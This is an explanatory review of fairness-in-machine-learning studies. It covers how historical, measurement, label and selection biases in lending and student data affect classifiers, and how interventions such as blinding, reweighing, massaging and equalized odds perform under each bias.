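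Equalizing true positive rates lowers accuracy much less, by under one percentage point at strength 4, because the model only has to close the gap between 88% and 79%. It also brings the two admission rates closer together. But the extra women admitted are those just below the old cut-off, who are more likely than not to be unqualified, so the gap in the share of admitted applicants who are qualified widens.

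Because the labels include the effects of worse schooling, a college can use these accuracy figures to see how many more students would struggle under demographic parity, but the figures don't determine whether it should accept that increase to offset an earlier injustice.

### When the test understates ability

When the scores had measurement bias, the ordinary model was slightly less accurate than with unbiased scores, but no less fair. Because it had both the score and the applicant's sex, it could learn that a woman with a given score was as able as a man with a higher one.

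The small loss of accuracy comes from random error in the recorded scores, because a model can undo a fixed penalty of any size if it knows who received it. *BiasOnDemand*, the code documentation by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, states that the program replaces the true feature with the error-prone one whenever the bias is above zero. The random error does not grow with the bias, so most of the loss should appear at the lowest setting, 0.1.

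Blinding takes that knowledge away. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a college. In each group, 25 people have an ability worth 1000 points on the test, 25 have 1100, 25 have 1200 and 25 have 1300. Applicants need an ability of 1200 to do well in the course. The test measures men correctly but gives every woman 100 points too few:

| Recorded score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | None | 25 unqualified |
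| 1000 | 25 unqualified | 25 unqualified |
| 1100 | 25 unqualified | 25 qualified |
| 1200 | 25 qualified | 25 qualified |
| 1300 | 25 qualified | None |

A model that uses sex can make no mistakes by setting the cut-off at 1200 for men and 1100 for women. A blinded model has to treat all 50 applicants with a score of 1100 alike. If it rejects them, it admits 50 men and 25 women, and rejects half of the qualified women. If it admits them, it admits 75 men and 50 women, and a third of the admitted men are unqualified. In both cases, its accuracy is 87.5% and it admits 25 more men than women from two equally able groups.

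In the simulation, scores vary continuously and contain random error, so a blinded model makes both kinds of mistake. Baumann and colleagues found that blinding reduced accuracy further and created unfairness by every measure they used. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Lipton and colleagues.

The ordinary model could correct women's scores only because its labels were accurate. It learned what a given score predicted for women from how well women with that score performed. If the labels had understated women's performance by as much as the test did, no one could have detected the bias from the data.

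### When women repay less often than similar men

In the lending experiments, the bias is in the label instead. With historical bias, women are less likely to repay than men who have the same resources and live in the same zone. The results for the ordinary model and both kinds of cut-off were very similar to those for historical bias on test scores. This is because resources have a weight of 1 in the hidden score that determines the label, so taking 4 from a woman's resources lowers her score as much as taking 4 from it directly, and the same women end up with negative labels.

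Unlike before, blinding equalized approval rates. In this experiment men and women have the same spread of resources and zones, and sex is the only input that reveals which applicants face the penalty, so a model without it cannot approve men more often. At strength 4 it approves 43% of each group with an accuracy of 81%, exactly as under demographic parity. It also makes the same mistakes, refusing some men who would have repaid and approving some women who will default.

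### When clerks mark women down

Under label bias, the lender's files look almost the same as under historical bias on the label, apart from some extra random error. At strength 4, 62% of men and about 30% of women are recorded as creditworthy. An ordinary model trained on either set of files approves 62% of men and 27% of women, but under label bias 62% of the women are actually creditworthy too.

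The next table compares the two cases and leaves out that extra error. "Equal approval" stands for either blinding or demographic parity, which give the same decisions here.

| | Historical bias, ordinary model | Historical bias, equal approval | Label bias, ordinary model | Label bias, equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 62% | 43% | 62% | 43% |
| Women approved | 27% | 43% | 27% | 43% |
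| Creditworthy men approved | 88% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Creditworthy women approved | 79% | 95% | 44% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 81% | 75% | 78% |

The decisions are identical in both cases, but equal approval lowers accuracy under historical bias and raises it under label bias. A lender can't tell from its files alone which case it is in. If it scores a model against the recorded labels, it gets the figures in the historical columns even when the clerks are at fault. It would then conclude that the ordinary model is 87% accurate and that equal approval lowers accuracy by six points, when the ordinary model is 75% accurate and equal approval raises accuracy by three.

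Equalizing true positive rates failed in this experiment. The ordinary model approves 88% of the men recorded as creditworthy and 79% of the women, so there is little to correct. After the correction, it would still approve only about half of the truly creditworthy women, against 85% of the men. The clerks wrongly recorded some creditworthy women as uncreditworthy, so refusing them does not lower the recorded true positive rate. Baumann and colleagues found that the other criteria that depend on recorded labels also failed, and warned that a lender using them would wrongly judge its model to be fair and accurate.

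This result only appears to contradict Blum and Stangl's theorem about equal opportunity, because the theorem assumes that people lose positive labels at random. In the simulation, the women who lose them are mostly those closest to the cut-off. Those who keep them are the strongest applicants, whom almost any model would approve, so their approval rate is a poor guide to how the model treats the rest.

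Blinding and demographic parity avoid this problem because neither uses recorded labels to decide what counts as fair. Baumann and colleagues write that the two methods "fully mitigate any measurement bias" on the label. That is true of the gaps between the groups, but the label errors still reduce accuracy. Equal approval gives an accuracy of 78%, whereas a model trained on correct labels would reach 85%. The blinded model learns from both men's accurate labels and women's overly strict ones, so its standard falls halfway between them. It approves 43% of applicants, although 62% are creditworthy. Demographic parity leads to the same standard because its cut-offs have to fit both groups' recorded labels as closely as possible. To do better, the lender would have to correct the labels or find out how strict the clerks had been.

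Defrance and colleagues later found a similar gain in accuracy with human bias, when they scored fairness methods against students' actual results.

### What sex adds to the other features

Whether blinding helps depends on what a model can learn from sex that it couldn't learn from the other features:

| Bias | What sex adds | Effect of blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Historical, on the feature | Nothing | None |
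| Measurement, on the feature | How to read a woman's recorded score | New gaps, lower accuracy |
| Historical, on the label | Women's real difference in repayment | Equal approval, lower accuracy |
| Measurement, on the label | How strict the clerks were with women | Equal approval, higher accuracy |

Anyone who doesn't know how the data came about therefore can't be sure whether blinding will help or hurt. Checking the data can resolve part of this uncertainty. If men and women with the same recorded features have the same recorded outcomes, blinding a well-trained model will change little. If women do better than men with the same features, the features probably understate women's ability, and blinding is likely to hurt them. These checks assume accurate labels. If women do worse than men with the same features, either women really repay less often or the clerks have treated them unfairly,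 and collecting more files of the same kind won't show which.

The two cases where blinding equalized approval also depend on resources and zones being unrelated to sex in the simulation. In real files, other features often correlate with sex, so a blinded model could still reproduce much of the clerks' bias. Demographic parity avoids this problem because the lender sets the cut-offs for each group directly, but the lender must know each applicant's sex and be willing to use it in decisions.

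### When the penalty differs between women

Demographic parity worked under label bias partly because the clerks took the same amount off every woman's score. Such a penalty leaves the women correctly ranked by creditworthiness, so a lower cut-off for women offsets it. Changing a group's cut-off can't help if the ranking itself is wrong. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific cut-offs would be less effective if the errors depended on other features.

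In their non-linear test, clerks make errors of this kind. They are too strict with women below the median resource and too lenient with other women. *plots.py* runs the test at the same 13 strengths. For example, two women might be assessed with a bias of 4 and no random error. The median is about 5, and the cut-off for a positive label is 3.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 4 | 6 |
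| Zone | 0 (best) | 3 (worst) |
| True score | 4 | 0 |
| Recorded score, same penalty for all women | 0 | −4 |
| Recorded score, non-linear bias | 0 | 4 |

The first woman is creditworthy and the second is not. If both lose 4 points, the first still ranks higher, and a cut-off of −1 for women classifies both correctly. Under the non-linear bias, the second woman ranks higher, so any cut-off that approves the first also approves the second.

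The damage would also be hard to notice from approval rates. By the generator's equations, an ordinary model trained on these labels approves all women with above-median resources and rejects the rest, whatever zone they live in. It approves 50% of women and 43% of men. A demographic parity check would show a modest gap in women's favour, and closing it would change few decisions. But the model is right about only 80% of women, compared with 86% of men, because its decisions about women depend very little on where they live.

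Blinding does better on fairness. Resources, zones and true creditworthiness are still unrelated to sex, so a model that doesn't use sex treats the two groups alike by every measure, whatever form the clerks' bias takes. But the bad labels now affect men as well. At strength 4, the blinded model refuses nearly everyone with below-median resources. For example, a man with resources of 4.5 in the best zone has a 77% chance of being creditworthy, but the model turns him down because the clerks marked down similar women.

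## Wrong labels and missing people in student records

Baumann and colleagues simulated loan and college applicants using equations that kept most of the applicants' features unrelated to sex. In 2026, Legast and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real students' records. They lowered some students' scores or deleted some students' records, then trained models on the distorted data with and without eight interventions. They evaluated each model on both the original and the distorted version of its test set. Three of the interventions had already appeared in a workshop paper, *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025).

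### Students with nearly equal pass rates

One dataset covers 649 students on a Portuguese course, and the model predicts whether a student's final grade reaches the pass mark of 10. The other two come from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, and cover one STEM course and one social science course. In both, a pass or distinction counts as a positive outcome, and a fail or withdrawal counts as a negative one.

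| Dataset | Students | Share who are male | Gap in pass rates | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course | 649 | 41% | 5.7 points | 85% |
| Portuguese course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 0 | 81% |
| Open University, STEM | 7,040 | 82% | 2.5 points | 48% |
| Open University, social science | 7,632 | 12% | 2.6 points | 49% |

To make the balanced version, Legast and colleagues randomly deleted girls with passing grades until the two groups were the same size and had the same number of passes. Based on the figures in the table, this removed 117 girls and left 216 passes and 50 fails in each group.

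Male students pass slightly less often in the original data, and Legast and colleagues treat them as the disadvantaged group throughout. They considered the data fair enough to serve as a reference because the gaps are small and an earlier analysis had found that gender had very little effect on Open University results. They assume that every student has the label he or she deserves and that the students in the data represent the population. They argue that even if some bias remains in the original data, the experiment still measures how far a model trained on a distorted copy departs from that data. That is a fair reply, but a model that recovers the original would then recover some of the old bias too.

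### Lowered scores and three kinds of deletion

For label bias they adapted the formula from *Bias on Demand*:

$$S_b = S - \beta_l \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N, \qquad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \beta_n \cdot \text{scale})$$

$S$ is the student's true score, $A$ is 1 for male students, and the scale is half the distance between the highest and lowest scores in the data. Portuguese grades run from 0 to 20, so if both extremes occur, the scale is 10. A strength of $\beta_l=0.3$ then subtracts 3 marks from every boy's score, so a boy who earned a 12 is recorded with a 9 and fails. The noise $N$ has a standard deviation of about one mark in this dataset ($\beta_n=0.1$) and affects girls too.

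The Open University data have only four outcomes. Legast and colleagues assigned numbers to them and doubled $\beta_n$ to 0.2 for this dataset. Without noise, increasing the penalty would fail no men until it was large enough to fail every man with an ordinary pass at once.

The study deletes students in three different ways, with $p_u$ as the share deleted:

- *Random selection* deletes male students regardless of their results.
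- *Self-selection* deletes the male students with the lowest scores. Legast and colleagues compare it to job applications in male-dominated fields, where less qualified women are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men.
- *Malicious selection* deletes male students who passed and female students who failed, as someone might who wanted to make men look worse.

Here is what each does to a class of 100 men and 100 women, half of whom pass, when $p_u$ is 0.4:

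| | Men who pass | Men who fail | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Random selection | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Self-selection | 50 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| Malicious selection | 30 | 50 | 38% | 63% |

Self-selection makes the remaining men look better than men in general. A model trained on these records will tend to overrate men and be unfair to women, even though the selection was stricter for men. Several results below depend on this effect.

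Legast and colleagues tested each bias at ten strengths. They trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest at each strength, and they focus on the random forest because it was the most accurate and stable. They averaged the results over ten splits of the data for label bias and five for selection bias, where deleting students leaves fewer to test on.

They measured accuracy, the gap in predicted pass rates (demographic parity) and the equalized-odds gap. They also used two measures of how a model treats individuals. *Consistency* compares each student's prediction with those of the five most similar students, ignoring sex, and gives credit only when at least four of the five agree. The *generalized entropy index* gives each student a benefit $b_i$, which is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for an undeserved pass and 0 for an undeserved fail. It then measures how unequal the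 benefits are:

$$\mathrm{GEI} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of students and $\mu$ is the average benefit. A perfect model scores 0. If a model wrongly fails 20 of 100 students and is right about the rest, the average benefit is 0.8 and the index is 0.125.

### What happened without an intervention

Label bias made accuracy, fairness between groups and fairness to individuals much worse as the penalty grew. On the social science course, however, overall accuracy barely changed, because fewer than 12% of the students were men and only men received the penalty. The measures that compare men with women still showed the harm, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy could have missed.

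Deleting male students at random had almost no effect on the Open University courses. The remaining men are a random sample of all the men, so the relationship between their features and their results stays the same. The same happened in Baumann's simulations.

Random deletion had a larger, though still limited, effect on the dataset of 649 Portuguese students, which is much smaller and starts with a bigger difference between boys and girls. Deleting boys raises the overall pass rate from 85% towards the girls' 87%, so the model learns from data with a slightly inflated pass rate. (Legast and colleagues write that the overall rate falls, but their figures imply that it rises.) The balanced version declined less, and Legast and colleagues attribute most of its small decline to the loss of data. They conclude that random deletion can amplify another bias already present, in this case the boys'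 lower pass rate.

Self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on the two large courses when the model had all 17 features, except when malicious selection was extreme. These features include counts of assignments and logins, which predict results well. Legast and colleagues then made the task harder by using only nine features, mostly background details such as region, age band and previous education. With these features, both kinds of selection made the models clearly less fair.

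The odds equation of Favier and colleagues helps explain why strong features protect a model. Malicious selection with $p_u=0.4$ keeps 60% of the men who passed and all the men who failed, so it multiplies each man's odds of passing by 0.6. Take two men who should both pass:

| | True chance of passing | Chance after 40% deletion | Chance after 90% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 95% | 92% | 66% |
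| Weak evidence | 60% | 47% | 13% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the first man still passes after 90% of the successful men are deleted, but the second fails even after the milder deletion. Most students resemble the first man when the features are strongly predictive, so few decisions change. But when the features are weak, many students are near the cut-off, and the model relies more on sex to tell them apart. Label bias is harder to withstand because the penalty can mislabel nearly every man with a given set of features, leaving the model almost no correctly labelled men of that kind to learn from.

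Small datasets were also more vulnerable. Self-selection reduced fairness in both versions of the Portuguese data. Malicious selection had little effect on either version until it reached a certain strength, which was higher for the balanced version.

### Training without the disadvantaged group

The strongest setting for self-selection deletes every male student. On the Open University data with nine features, a model trained only on the remaining women was at least as good overall as one trained on the complete, undistorted data. The STEM course has only about 1,290 women, so this model learned from less than a fifth of the original students.

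The result makes sense if the same features predict success for men and women. The model can then learn to predict success for both from women's records, whereas adding a self-selected sample of men gives it a wrong estimate of how often men pass. Both versions of the Portuguese data had too few students left for this to work.

Legast and colleagues also removed all the men and trained on the remaining women under malicious selection, which distorts women's records as well. The gaps between groups were close to zero in every dataset because the model had no way to learn a difference between men and women. But the sample had too few failing women, so the model could be too lenient with everyone. With 17 features and thousands of students, accuracy stayed near the level reached with undistorted data, except under the heaviest deletion. It did not stay near that level with nine features, and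 it dropped sharply in the Portuguese data.

These results give some support to Ceccon and colleagues' suggestion that developers keep scarce, high-quality data on a disadvantaged group for testing instead of training. Doing so would be a poor idea wherever the features mean different things for the two groups. In Baumann and colleagues' admissions example, where a test understated women's ability, a model trained only on men would have rejected many qualified women.

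### Eight interventions on wrong labels

Legast and colleagues compared the interventions on the two Open University courses and the balanced Portuguese data. They left out random selection because it gave the interventions almost nothing to correct, and the original Portuguese data because its groups were not similar enough.

Reweighing, massaging and blinding act before training, and the other five interventions adjust a finished model's predictions. Three of those five are versions of the reject-option method. The online guide *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that this method assumes bias is most likely to have affected ambiguous cases. It relabels people in a band around the cut-off, in the disadvantaged group's favour. By default, AIF360, the toolkit that Legast and colleagues used, tries 100 cut-offs with 50 band widths for each, then chooses the most accurate combination that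 keeps the selected fairness gap within five percentage points.

One of the three versions is meant to close the gap in predicted pass rates, another the gap in true positive rates, and the third the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

With wrong labels, the version based on predicted pass rates worked best when the bias was moderate or strong. Label bias pushes men who deserve to pass below the cut-off, so passing the men in the band reverses many of those mistakes. The target is also sound, since wrong labels don't distort the gap in predicted pass rates and the original groups did pass at similar rates. However, this version lowered accuracy in the balanced Portuguese data when the bias was weak.

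Massaging applies the same idea to the training labels. It narrowed the gaps between groups everywhere except on the balanced data before any bias was added, where three of the ten splits produced models that predicted no boys would fail. Any gains in accuracy were moderate, and in a few cases accuracy fell slightly.

Reweighing mostly helped, though several other methods did better, and it could reduce accuracy when the bias was strong. In Blum and Stangl's model, where the label errors are random, reweighing corrects label bias completely. Here the penalty falls hardest on students just above the pass mark, and giving extra weight to the men who kept their passes cannot make up for the passes those students lost.

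Blinding also did well, except on the STEM course. A blinded model learns one rule from everyone's labels, so its quality depends on how many of them are wrong. Suppose the records wrongly list 40% of the men who passed, chosen at random, as having failed, and consider a student with a true 70% chance of passing. On the social science course, where few students are men, the blinded model would estimate the chance at about 67%. On the STEM course, it would estimate 47% and predict that the student fails, whether male or female. The model would treat men and women equally but make wrong predictions for many students of both sexes.

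Methods based on equalized odds were less reliable because their target is calculated from the recorded labels. One method, *equalized odds postprocessing*, randomly changes some predictions, with probabilities chosen to equalize error rates on the recorded labels while losing as little accuracy as possible. It sometimes narrowed the true gaps but usually reduced accuracy and individual fairness, and it mostly widened the equalized-odds gap when bias was weak.

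A variant, *calibrated equalized odds*, is designed to preserve calibration: of the students given a 70% chance of passing, about 70% should pass. It picks students at random and replaces their predictions with their group's average. When labels were wrong, it had no effect or did harm.

The two reject-option versions based on error rates also retained some bias. The one based on true positive rates still narrowed or maintained both gaps in every dataset, and it was one of the two best methods on the STEM course. It probably did well because it moved predictions in the right direction, even though its target was flawed.

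### The same interventions on missing students

Selection bias changed the ranking. Reweighing did very well under both self-selection and malicious selection. In the example class after malicious selection, 30 men pass and 50 fail, while 50 women pass and 30 fail. Reweighing gives passing men and failing women a weight of 1.33 and everyone else a weight of 0.8. The men and the women then each have a total weight of 40 for passes and 40 for fails, as in an undistorted sample.

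Reweighing corrects self-selection less exactly. The weights give both groups a pass rate of 62.5%, when the true rate is 50%. The ten failing men who remain are also the best of the original 50 failing men, so counting each of them more than twice doesn't replace the weakest. Reweighing still kept the gaps low and either improved accuracy or left it about the same. The main exceptions were in the balanced Portuguese data, where it slightly widened the gap in predicted pass rates at low and medium bias strengths. Legast and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can make up for some of the remaining distortion because reweighing doesn't change the labels.

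Massaging did very poorly. In the maliciously selected class, it would relabel ten failing men as passing and ten passing women as failing, making both pass rates 50%. But all 160 labels were correct, so massaging would add 20 wrong labels to the training data to make up for missing students. On the STEM course, it produced a growing bias in favour of men as more students were missing from the data. The harm was fairly small in the balanced Portuguese data.

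The reject-option method based on predicted pass rates also overcorrected, because it is designed to equalize pass rates in a distorted sample. It overcorrected more than massaging did under malicious selection, perhaps because it changes the final predictions directly, while a model trained on massaged labels can still learn from the rest of the data.

Blinding was again among the best methods. Malicious selection removes passes from one group and fails from the other, so part of the damage cancels out when a model ignores sex. If the groups are the same size and have similar features, the damage cancels out completely, because the combined class still has 80 passes and 80 fails.

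Neither equalized-odds method worked well. Equalized odds postprocessing worked better with missing students than with wrong labels, but it increased bias in several cases and usually lowered accuracy when it reduced bias. Under malicious selection, calibrated equalized odds did more damage as more students were missing. An imperfect model can be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds only if both groups have the same base rate. The groups' base rates were close in the original data, but malicious selection drives them apart, so the method has to compromise more as more students are removed.

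This table summarizes the findings for all eight:

| Intervention | Wrong labels | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helps | Works very well | Works very well |
| Blinding | Helps, unless most students belong to the mislabelled group | Works very well | Works very well |
| Massaging | Narrows gaps, with little gain in accuracy | Overcorrects | Adds a large bias |
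| Reject option, predicted pass rates | Best at moderate and high strengths | Overcorrects | Adds bias and lowers accuracy |
| Reject option, true positive rates | Narrows or maintains gaps | Varies, but helps on the STEM course | Adds a large bias |
| Reject option, average of error-rate gaps | Similar to the version above | Similar to the version above | Similar to the version above |
| Equalized odds postprocessing | Mixed, usually at a cost in accuracy | Mixed, usually at a cost in accuracy | Mixed, usually at a cost in accuracy |
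| Calibrated equalized odds | No help, or harm | Harm grows with the bias | No help, and sometimes harm |

Some of the methods could not run when the added bias was strong. Equalized odds postprocessing, for example, fails when the model predicts the same result for everyone in one group.

### Why relabelling makes self-selection worse

In the example class after self-selection, 50 of the 60 remaining men pass, compared with 50 of the 100 women. To narrow this gap, an intervention would have to fail some men or pass some women. Massaging and the reject-option methods are designed for data that underrates men. They can only pass more men and fail more women, so at best they leave the bias unchanged.

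Massaging did more harm here than the reject-option method based on predicted pass rates. It changed many correct training labels, and the model then learned from the resulting false labels. The reject-option method started from an ordinary model that self-selection had affected only slightly, so it had fewer predictions to change. Some of those predictions were probably wrong already.

The AIF360 code can also use a band of zero width, which relabels nobody. But no band can narrow a gap that favours men, so the program can meet its five-point limit only by moving the cut-off for everyone. If the cut-off moves far enough, nearly all students pass or nearly all fail, and the groups look equal. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so much.

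Users of these methods therefore need to know more than which group has historically faced discrimination. If a firm discourages all but the strongest women from applying, women may have the higher success rate in its files, and a method that relabels in their favour would increase the error. Users could at least spot the mismatch by comparing success rates in the training data, because the group that the method is supposed to help would already have the higher rate.

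### Rankings on the biased test set

Many of the rankings changed when Legast and colleagues scored the same models on distorted test data. On the STEM course with label bias, the reject-option versions based on predicted pass rates and on true positive rates were the two best methods when scored against the original labels, but both appeared inaccurate and unfair when scored against the recorded labels. Massaging, blinding and equalized odds postprocessing looked good by the recorded labels, even though all three had lost a great deal of accuracy by the original labels.

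Malicious selection made the evaluation misleading in another way, because even a perfect model would appear to discriminate against men on the distorted test set. On the STEM course, reweighing, blinding and the two reject-option versions based on error rates improved both accuracy and fairness on the original data. On the distorted test set, they appeared to reduce accuracy without closing the gap in predicted pass rates. Massaging and the reject-option version based on predicted pass rates seemed to close the gap, but they did so by treating women unfairly.

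An evaluator can't correct for this by reversing the ranking. With label bias, a good model will score badly on measures that use the recorded labels, but so will a model that is wrong in other ways. With selection bias, the best methods were those whose scores on the distorted test set stayed closest to the ordinary model's. Legast and colleagues concluded that neither pattern was enough to judge an intervention without undistorted test data.

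*ProbLog4Fairness* reports a similar reversal with bias that came from people. Its experiment used the student records of Lenders and Calders, which include both true results and biased labels. The method lets a user describe how the labels became biased. The researchers assumed that the true results were unrelated to sex and that they knew how often the labels were wrong. Their method had a higher F1 score than the other interventions on the true results, but the others appeared better on the biased labels. Few users would know the error rate in advance, so the method's advantage over those without that information is less impressive than the reversal.

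In the study by Legast and colleagues, several interventions improved both accuracy and fairness when evaluated on the original data. Demographic parity and equalized odds always improved together, which was possible because men and women passed at nearly the same rate in that data.

### Conditions the study did not test

The good results for blinding depend heavily on these datasets. Sex had almost no relationship with passing in the original records, so a model lost very little by ignoring it. Legast and colleagues expect blinding to work less well where other features reveal a person's group. Reweighing and the methods that equalize predicted pass rates also benefit when groups start with similar pass rates.

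Legast and colleagues left out interventions that act during training, although more publications propose these than any other type. Favier and Calders had found that optimizing accuracy and a fairness measure together can lead a model to select the worst members of a minority group over better ones. That may be a good reason to avoid such methods, but because they were excluded, the study does not show how they compare with the other eight interventions.

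It is also hard to tell which features of a dataset made an intervention succeed or fail. The STEM course, with mostly men, and the social science course, with mostly women, are useful to compare, but they also differ in subject and in the students they attract. The balanced Portuguese data differ from both in size, pass rate and type of feature. Legast and colleagues acknowledge that separating these influences would require a more controlled experiment.

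Each experiment added only one bias. But a school whose teachers mark boys down may also lose its weakest boys before the final exam. Label bias would then lower the boys' recorded pass rate, while self-selection would raise it. The two effects could cancel out in the pass rate and still leave many individual boys with the wrong label.

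## Several biases at once

In a hypothetical school with 100 boys and 100 girls, 60 of each deserve to pass. Teachers wrongly fail 12 of the deserving boys, and the 20 weakest boys drop out before the final exam.

| | Boys who pass | Boys who fail | Boys' pass rate | Girls' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True results | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Teachers fail 12 deserving boys | 48 | 52 | 48% | 60% |
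| The 20 weakest boys also leave | 48 | 32 | 60% | 60% |

The recorded gap ends up at zero, even though 12 of the 32 boys recorded as failing deserved to pass. A model that copied these records would pass every deserving girl but only 48 of the 60 deserving boys.

Interventions that work on the gap in pass rates would change nothing. Reweighing would give every student a weight of exactly 1, and massaging would leave every label as it was. If the school corrected the 12 mistakes, the boys' pass rate would rise to 75%, creating a 15-point gap in their favour. Anyone looking only at the gap would conclude that the correction had made the records less fair.

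Experiments with one bias at a time can't reveal this kind of interaction.

### Twenty-five combinations in simulated lending

Castelnovo and colleagues combined each of five versions of historical bias with each of five conditions of the records, producing 25 datasets. On each dataset they trained an ordinary random forest, a blinded one, and one adjusted to satisfy demographic parity. The next table gives the ordinary model's gap in approval rates, in percentage points. It omits the random deletion of women's records, which usually changed the gap only slightly.

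| Historical bias | Nothing else | Label bias | Mismeasured resources | Resources omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Two effects that cancel | 0.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| On resources | 12.6 | 25.1 | 11.8 | 36.7 |
| On repayment | 11.2 | 23.1 | 10.9 | 36.7 |
| On both | 25.1 | 37.4 | 27.0 | 36.7 |

The gaps produced by historical bias and label bias nearly add up. Historical bias on resources alone gives a gap of 12.6 points and label bias alone gives 11.2, while the two together give 25.1, against a sum of 23.8. With all three penalties the gap is 37.4, against a sum of 35.0. The generator makes this likely, because each penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the same hidden score. Penalties that fell on different women, or that grew with a woman's other disadvantages, might combine differently.

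Omitting resources leaves a gap of 1.2 points when there is no historical bias. When there is historical bias on resources, omitting them roughly triples the gap, from 12.6 to 36.7 points, because the model uses sex in place of salary.

The gap is 36.7 in all three of the bottom rows, even though the last has twice as much historical bias. This is probably because a model that uses only sex and zone must approve or refuse everyone of one sex in a zone together, so its gap can change only in jumps. If the zones had the same settings as in the 2023 experiments, each of the two middle zones would hold 37.5% of the applicants. Approving men but refusing women from one of these zones would produce almost exactly this gap.

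The second row simulates a case like the school's. Women earn less but live in better zones, and the two effects cancel. When the researchers removed the salary column, the ordinary model's gap rose to 9.8 points, and blinding raised it to 27.1. The blinded model could judge applicants only by their zone, which presumably made women look more creditworthy than they were, though the table gives only the size of each gap, not its direction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.7% for the ordinary model and 61.6% for the blinded one.

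### Interventions on mixed causes

Under label bias alone, blinding and demographic parity both closed the gap and improved accuracy on the true labels. Adding a real difference between the groups changes that result:

| Historical bias alongside label bias | Ordinary: accuracy, gap | Blinded: accuracy, gap | Demographic parity: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3%, 11.2 | 84.5%, 0.1 | 84.3%, 0.0 |
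| On resources | 84.0%, 25.1 | 84.9%, 13.1 | 83.7%, 0.1 |
| On repayment | 84.3%, 23.1 | 83.5%, 0.2 | 83.9%, 0.1 |
| On both | 84.6%, 37.4 | 84.3%, 13.3 | 81.2%, 0.1 |

Blinding worked best in the second row, where it cut the gap from 25.1 points to 13.1, close to the 12.6 that historical bias produces alone. It removed the clerks' penalty, which depended directly on sex, and left the historical one, which reached the model through the salary column. In the third row both penalties depend directly on sex, so blinding removed both and accuracy fell.

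Demographic parity removes every gap, regardless of its cause. When historical bias affected both resources and repayment, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and the difference in accuracy between men and women grew from 0.1 to 11.3 points.

Having too few women in the data can hide this loss of accuracy. With historical bias on both and no other distortion, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When women were also deleted at random, it lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the difference in accuracy between the groups rose from 4.2 to 6.5 points. Castelnovo and colleagues point out that the overall loss looks small in such data because the intervention changes decisions for fewer people. They recommend checking the difference in accuracy between the groups, which doesn't depend on how many women there are.

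They ran each combination of biases once, at a single strength, and leave varying the strength and averaging over many runs to future work. Differences of less than a point in these tables could therefore be due to chance. Their figures for the true gap in repayment are also hard to trust, because the gap is 12 points with the penalty on repayment alone but only 7 when a second penalty is added.

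### A penalty that is partly real

Baumann and colleagues combined historical and measurement bias at different strengths, in one experiment on test scores and in another on repayment labels.

For a feature such as a test score, the single-bias results suggest that the real gap will remain and that blinding will add to it. Castelnovo and colleagues' figures for this pair are consistent with this. The ordinary model's gap was 11.8 points, about the same as with historical bias alone, and blinding widened it to 19.1. Accuracy only fell from 81.5% to 81.4%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the wider gap.

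For labels, suppose women's recorded scores are 4 points below men's, partly because of a real difference in repayment and partly because of the clerks. Equal approval lowered true accuracy by six percentage points when the whole difference was real, and raised it by three when the clerks caused all of it. By the same approximations, if 2 points are real and the clerks caused the other 2, equal approval lowers accuracy from 83% to 82%.

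In the mixed case, the best possible model would approve 62% of men and 43% of women, with an accuracy of about 86%. The ordinary model approves 62% of men and 27% of women, and equal approval gives 43% for both. Neither is right, because the ordinary model keeps the whole gap and equal approval removes all of it. To find the better rule, a lender would need to know how much of the gap the clerks had caused.

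### Label bias and proxies

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added three distortions to real datasets, separately and jointly, and kept the test sets free of the added bias. They deleted a share of the disadvantaged group from the training data and changed a share of that group's positive labels to negative, setting each share to 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. They also altered the strength of proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group, as a first name often reveals sex. They strengthened proxies by adding a noisy copy of the sensitive attribute as a new feature and weakened them by removing the features that predicted the attribute best.

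They found that underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature usually assumes, and that label bias combined with proxies could be far more harmful. This may be because proxies let a model tell the groups apart. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same qualifications and a 60% chance of a positive label. Changing a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative lowers their recorded chance to 48%. A model that can't distinguish men from women estimates 54% for everyone and, with a cut-off of 50%, approves them all. With a perfect proxy for sex, the same model estimates 60% for men and 48% for women, so it approves the men and refuses the women.

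The proxy would do no harm here if the labels were accurate, because men and women would both have a 60% chance. Deleting the women from the training data would even help, because the model would then learn only from the men's correct labels. Legast and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on one sex alone. This works only if the features relate to the outcome in the same way for both sexes.

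Older injustices may remain in the reference labels. In the version of Adult that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income.

### A loan market with a peer network

In the experiments so far, the people in the data don't affect one another. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) instead builds an agent-based model, a simulation in which each applicant is a separate entity with its own attributes and behaviour.

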